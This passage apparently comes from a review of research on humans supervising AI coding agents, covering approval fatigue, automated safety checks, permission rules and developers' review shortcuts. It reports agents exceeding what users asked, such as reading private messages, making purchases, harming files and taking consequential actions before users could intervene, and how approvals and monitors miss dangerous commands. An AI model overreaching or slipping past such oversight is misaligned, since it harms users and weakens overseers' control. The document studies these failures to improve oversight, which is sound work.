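Most of the evidence comes from the older research. The doctors and essay writers were not supervising agents, so the studies of them show at most that abilities can fade when AI helps with a task. The interviews, which Passi helped to analyse, cover developers' habits at only one time, so they cannot show that anyone got worse.

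The last claim describes a possible feedback loop. Companies often train models on people's approvals. If tired users approve plans that are confidently worded and easy to skim, training will favour such plans, and later users will find it even easier to approve them without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have no data showing that it has happened.

Schrills and Franke support using older research because, they argue, AI intensifies known problems such as lost awareness without changing their structure. But they point out that modern systems learn their behaviour from data and can respond unpredictably, so experience with an agent may be a poorer guide to what it will do next. The older findings are therefore a reasonable first guess about agents, which the new studies can test.

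### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was designed to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file, which is level 5 on the 1978 scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone does not show fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 requests in 100 if only three were dangerous. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test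 was about.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain this decline but not most of the approvals, since about five in six testers approved the command even near the start. They may not have understood it, or may have cared less because the code was not theirs. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the beginning.

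Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check in this experiment, even though a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The company also has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often. In August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers.

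Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, varied how approval worked and measured how well people caught overreach. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

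One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions an AI model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent, including writing rules |
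|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Approve flagged actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Write rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Cutting the requests from 18 to 10 did not make people catch more unrequested actions, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone. The group with rules did worst because its members mostly postponed their decisions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved most of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Their ratings of their own control did not reliably differ from the other groups' ratings, so people can feel in control while blocking less.

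Some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful, which makes the results look worse than they are. In the group that approved every action, for example, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Even so, Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants read descriptions in ordinary language, and more than a third of the actions were suspect, while each tester had to spot one dangerous command in a whole session. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the contrast is consistent with older evidence that people are poor at noticing rare events.

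Reports from ordinary use point to the same two problems, too many requests and requests that are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the command's effect clear. A request to run a file called "setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. Because the sample includes only harmful cases, it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

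### How developers supervise agents at work

Users who approve everything automatically may still be watching the agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. These users were changing the agent's autonomy themselves, whereas Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a developer's design choice.

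Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

The interruptions are weak evidence that this supervision works. About 32 per cent of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures leave out mistakes nobody noticed. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. More frequent approval may therefore reflect habit rather than growing trust.

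*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of real coding sessions, allows a partial check of Anthropic's figures. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how they worked with it, and corrected it after a turn even more often. Anthropic had found that the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, but in *SWE-chat* it asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns. A supervisor who waits for the agent to ask for help may therefore wait too long.

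Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, possibly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

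Many developers relied on shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They assumed that it had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also trusted the agent more in unfamiliar areas, where they were least able to check its work. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Others were stricter, and one read and approved every line.

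These shortcuts save time, and some are sensible for a prototype that nobody will depend on. But in a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. The survey cannot show whether these demands weakened their understanding, since a developer who does not understand the code will also find it harder to monitor.

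### Understanding the work and taking it over

In the older experiments, researchers often switched the automation off and measured how well people coped. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues did something similar with 54 computer science students in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026). Each student built a web game based on noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited the code directly, and the rest used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code and extended the game without the agent.

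Students with the agent built the first version faster and more accurately, but they understood less of it. Their understanding was lower by more than 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large difference. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less than those who reviewed them.

The results for taking over were mixed. Students who had used the agent did slightly better on the extension, but they started with better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, those students did worse. The experiment supports the first half of the lumberjack effect, that more automation improves routine performance, but only partly supports the second, that it makes people perform worse when they have to take over. A manager who cares about the finished game might still prefer the agent, but has reason to worry if the programmer will have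 to repair it later.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured error detection more directly. Its 35 participants each wrote one short program themselves and another with a chatbot's help. The experimenters then planted faults in both, such as a number that was off by one. On average, participants found 11 per cent more faults in the code they had written themselves and finished the search 20 per cent faster. This resembles the generation effect that Onnasch and colleagues used to explain why people recover better when they choose each action. However, a chatbot leaves more of the work to its user than an agent does, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents.

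Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants working with the agent got the savings from an aquarium's annual passes wrong in ten of twelve attempts. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is still a reason not to judge a display by how much users like it.

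### How the settings differ

Several differences between an aircraft and a coding agent affect how far the older findings apply.

| Difference | Older settings | AI agents | Effect on the older findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene | Often seconds or minutes | Often hours before anyone uses the result, but sometimes none | Weaker for drafts, stronger for immediate actions |
| Reversibility | A crash or leak is permanent | Users can undo most actions | Weaker for most actions |
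| Readability | Instruments show a limited set of measurements | Plans and code are in text, but explanations may be wrong | Weaker for short work, stronger for long or unfamiliar work |
| Volume | Mostly a limited set of displays | Long logs and many edits, often changed again | Stronger |
| Visibility of failures | Some failures set off alarms or stop the machine | A wrong result often looks like a right one | Stronger |

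The best reason to expect less harm from inattentive supervisors is that most agent actions appear to be reversible. Anthropic used its own model to assess a sample of almost a million actions by agents and judged only 0.8 per cent irreversible, though it could not see everything that happened afterwards. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would take four irreversible ones on average. Somebody also has to notice a mistake before it can be undone.

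Time is less of an advantage when the agent acts before its user sees anything. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents in which agents failed their users. In 54 of 60 incidents in one category, users regained control only after a consequential action had begun or finished. The paper also includes 152 incidents in which people failed to catch an error. In 114 of them, the agent delivered a result that looked correct, and in the other 38 it carried the error into later steps.

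These hidden errors are more like the wrong commands that misled pilots in the icing experiment than the visibly stuck valve that nuclear crews handled about equally well at every setting. The older warnings therefore apply better to agents that make plausible mistakes than to agents that crash or report that they are stuck.

Hidden errors are harder to find when there are more edits to review. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. If a repair has 40 edits and needs three corrections, a careful developer may have to review all 40 edits four times, which makes 160 checks.

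### The case for less human review

Approving every action may be a poor use of attention. Developers can also oversee an agent by testing the finished code, comparing it with the previous version and restoring the old one if necessary. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out individual actions. This may be because plans give people more to disagree with, but users do not seem to approve everything by reflex.

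Testing code afterwards shifts the work of oversight from reading the code to checking the tests. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured every requirement. Somebody would then have to check that no requirement was missing. For example, a test that checks whether a shop charges each customer once will not reveal that the new code also sends customers' addresses to the wrong company.

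Other AI systems can share the reviewing, and they do not tire. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. People might do better if they saw only the few cases that were difficult for the check, but the experiment did not test this. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

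Human involvement can even lower quality. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred where the AI was better than the person. For example, if an AI got 95 of 100 decisions right, and a reviewer corrected three of its five mistakes but overturned seven of its correct decisions, only 91 would be right.

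This is a good argument against asking people to second-guess an agent that is more accurate than they are. It is weaker when the question is what the agent is allowed to do. An assistant might read bank statements very well, but only the user can decide whether it should read them.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help but doubt they are enough, because explanations can also encourage misplaced trust. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people practise without AI. They also suggest having reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still alert. This would measure attention directly, much as Anthropic did with its testers, though Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. They report no trial of the whole set of measures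 with people who oversee agents.

### What the new studies have not measured

None of these studies gave people the same working agent at several levels of autonomy and measured both how many errors they caught and how well they took over from it. Yan measured error detection under three arrangements, but used a scripted assistant and did not have people take over. Balepur and colleagues measured something close to a takeover, but compared two different tools.

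Mitchell and colleagues' central claim, that oversight wears people down over time, is also untested. The experiments can show poor short-term attention or understanding, but not lasting damage to a skill. A direct test would measure how well developers find faults without AI, have some supervise agents for six months while others write code themselves, and then measure both groups again.

The AI systems in the experiments are also becoming outdated. Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Oertel and colleagues used a small model with its reasoning mode switched off. Today's agents are much more capable, so their users may see fewer mistakes and have less practice at spotting them. These experiments cannot show how many of the remaining mistakes people would catch, so it is unclear whether having fewer mistakes outweighs the loss of practice.
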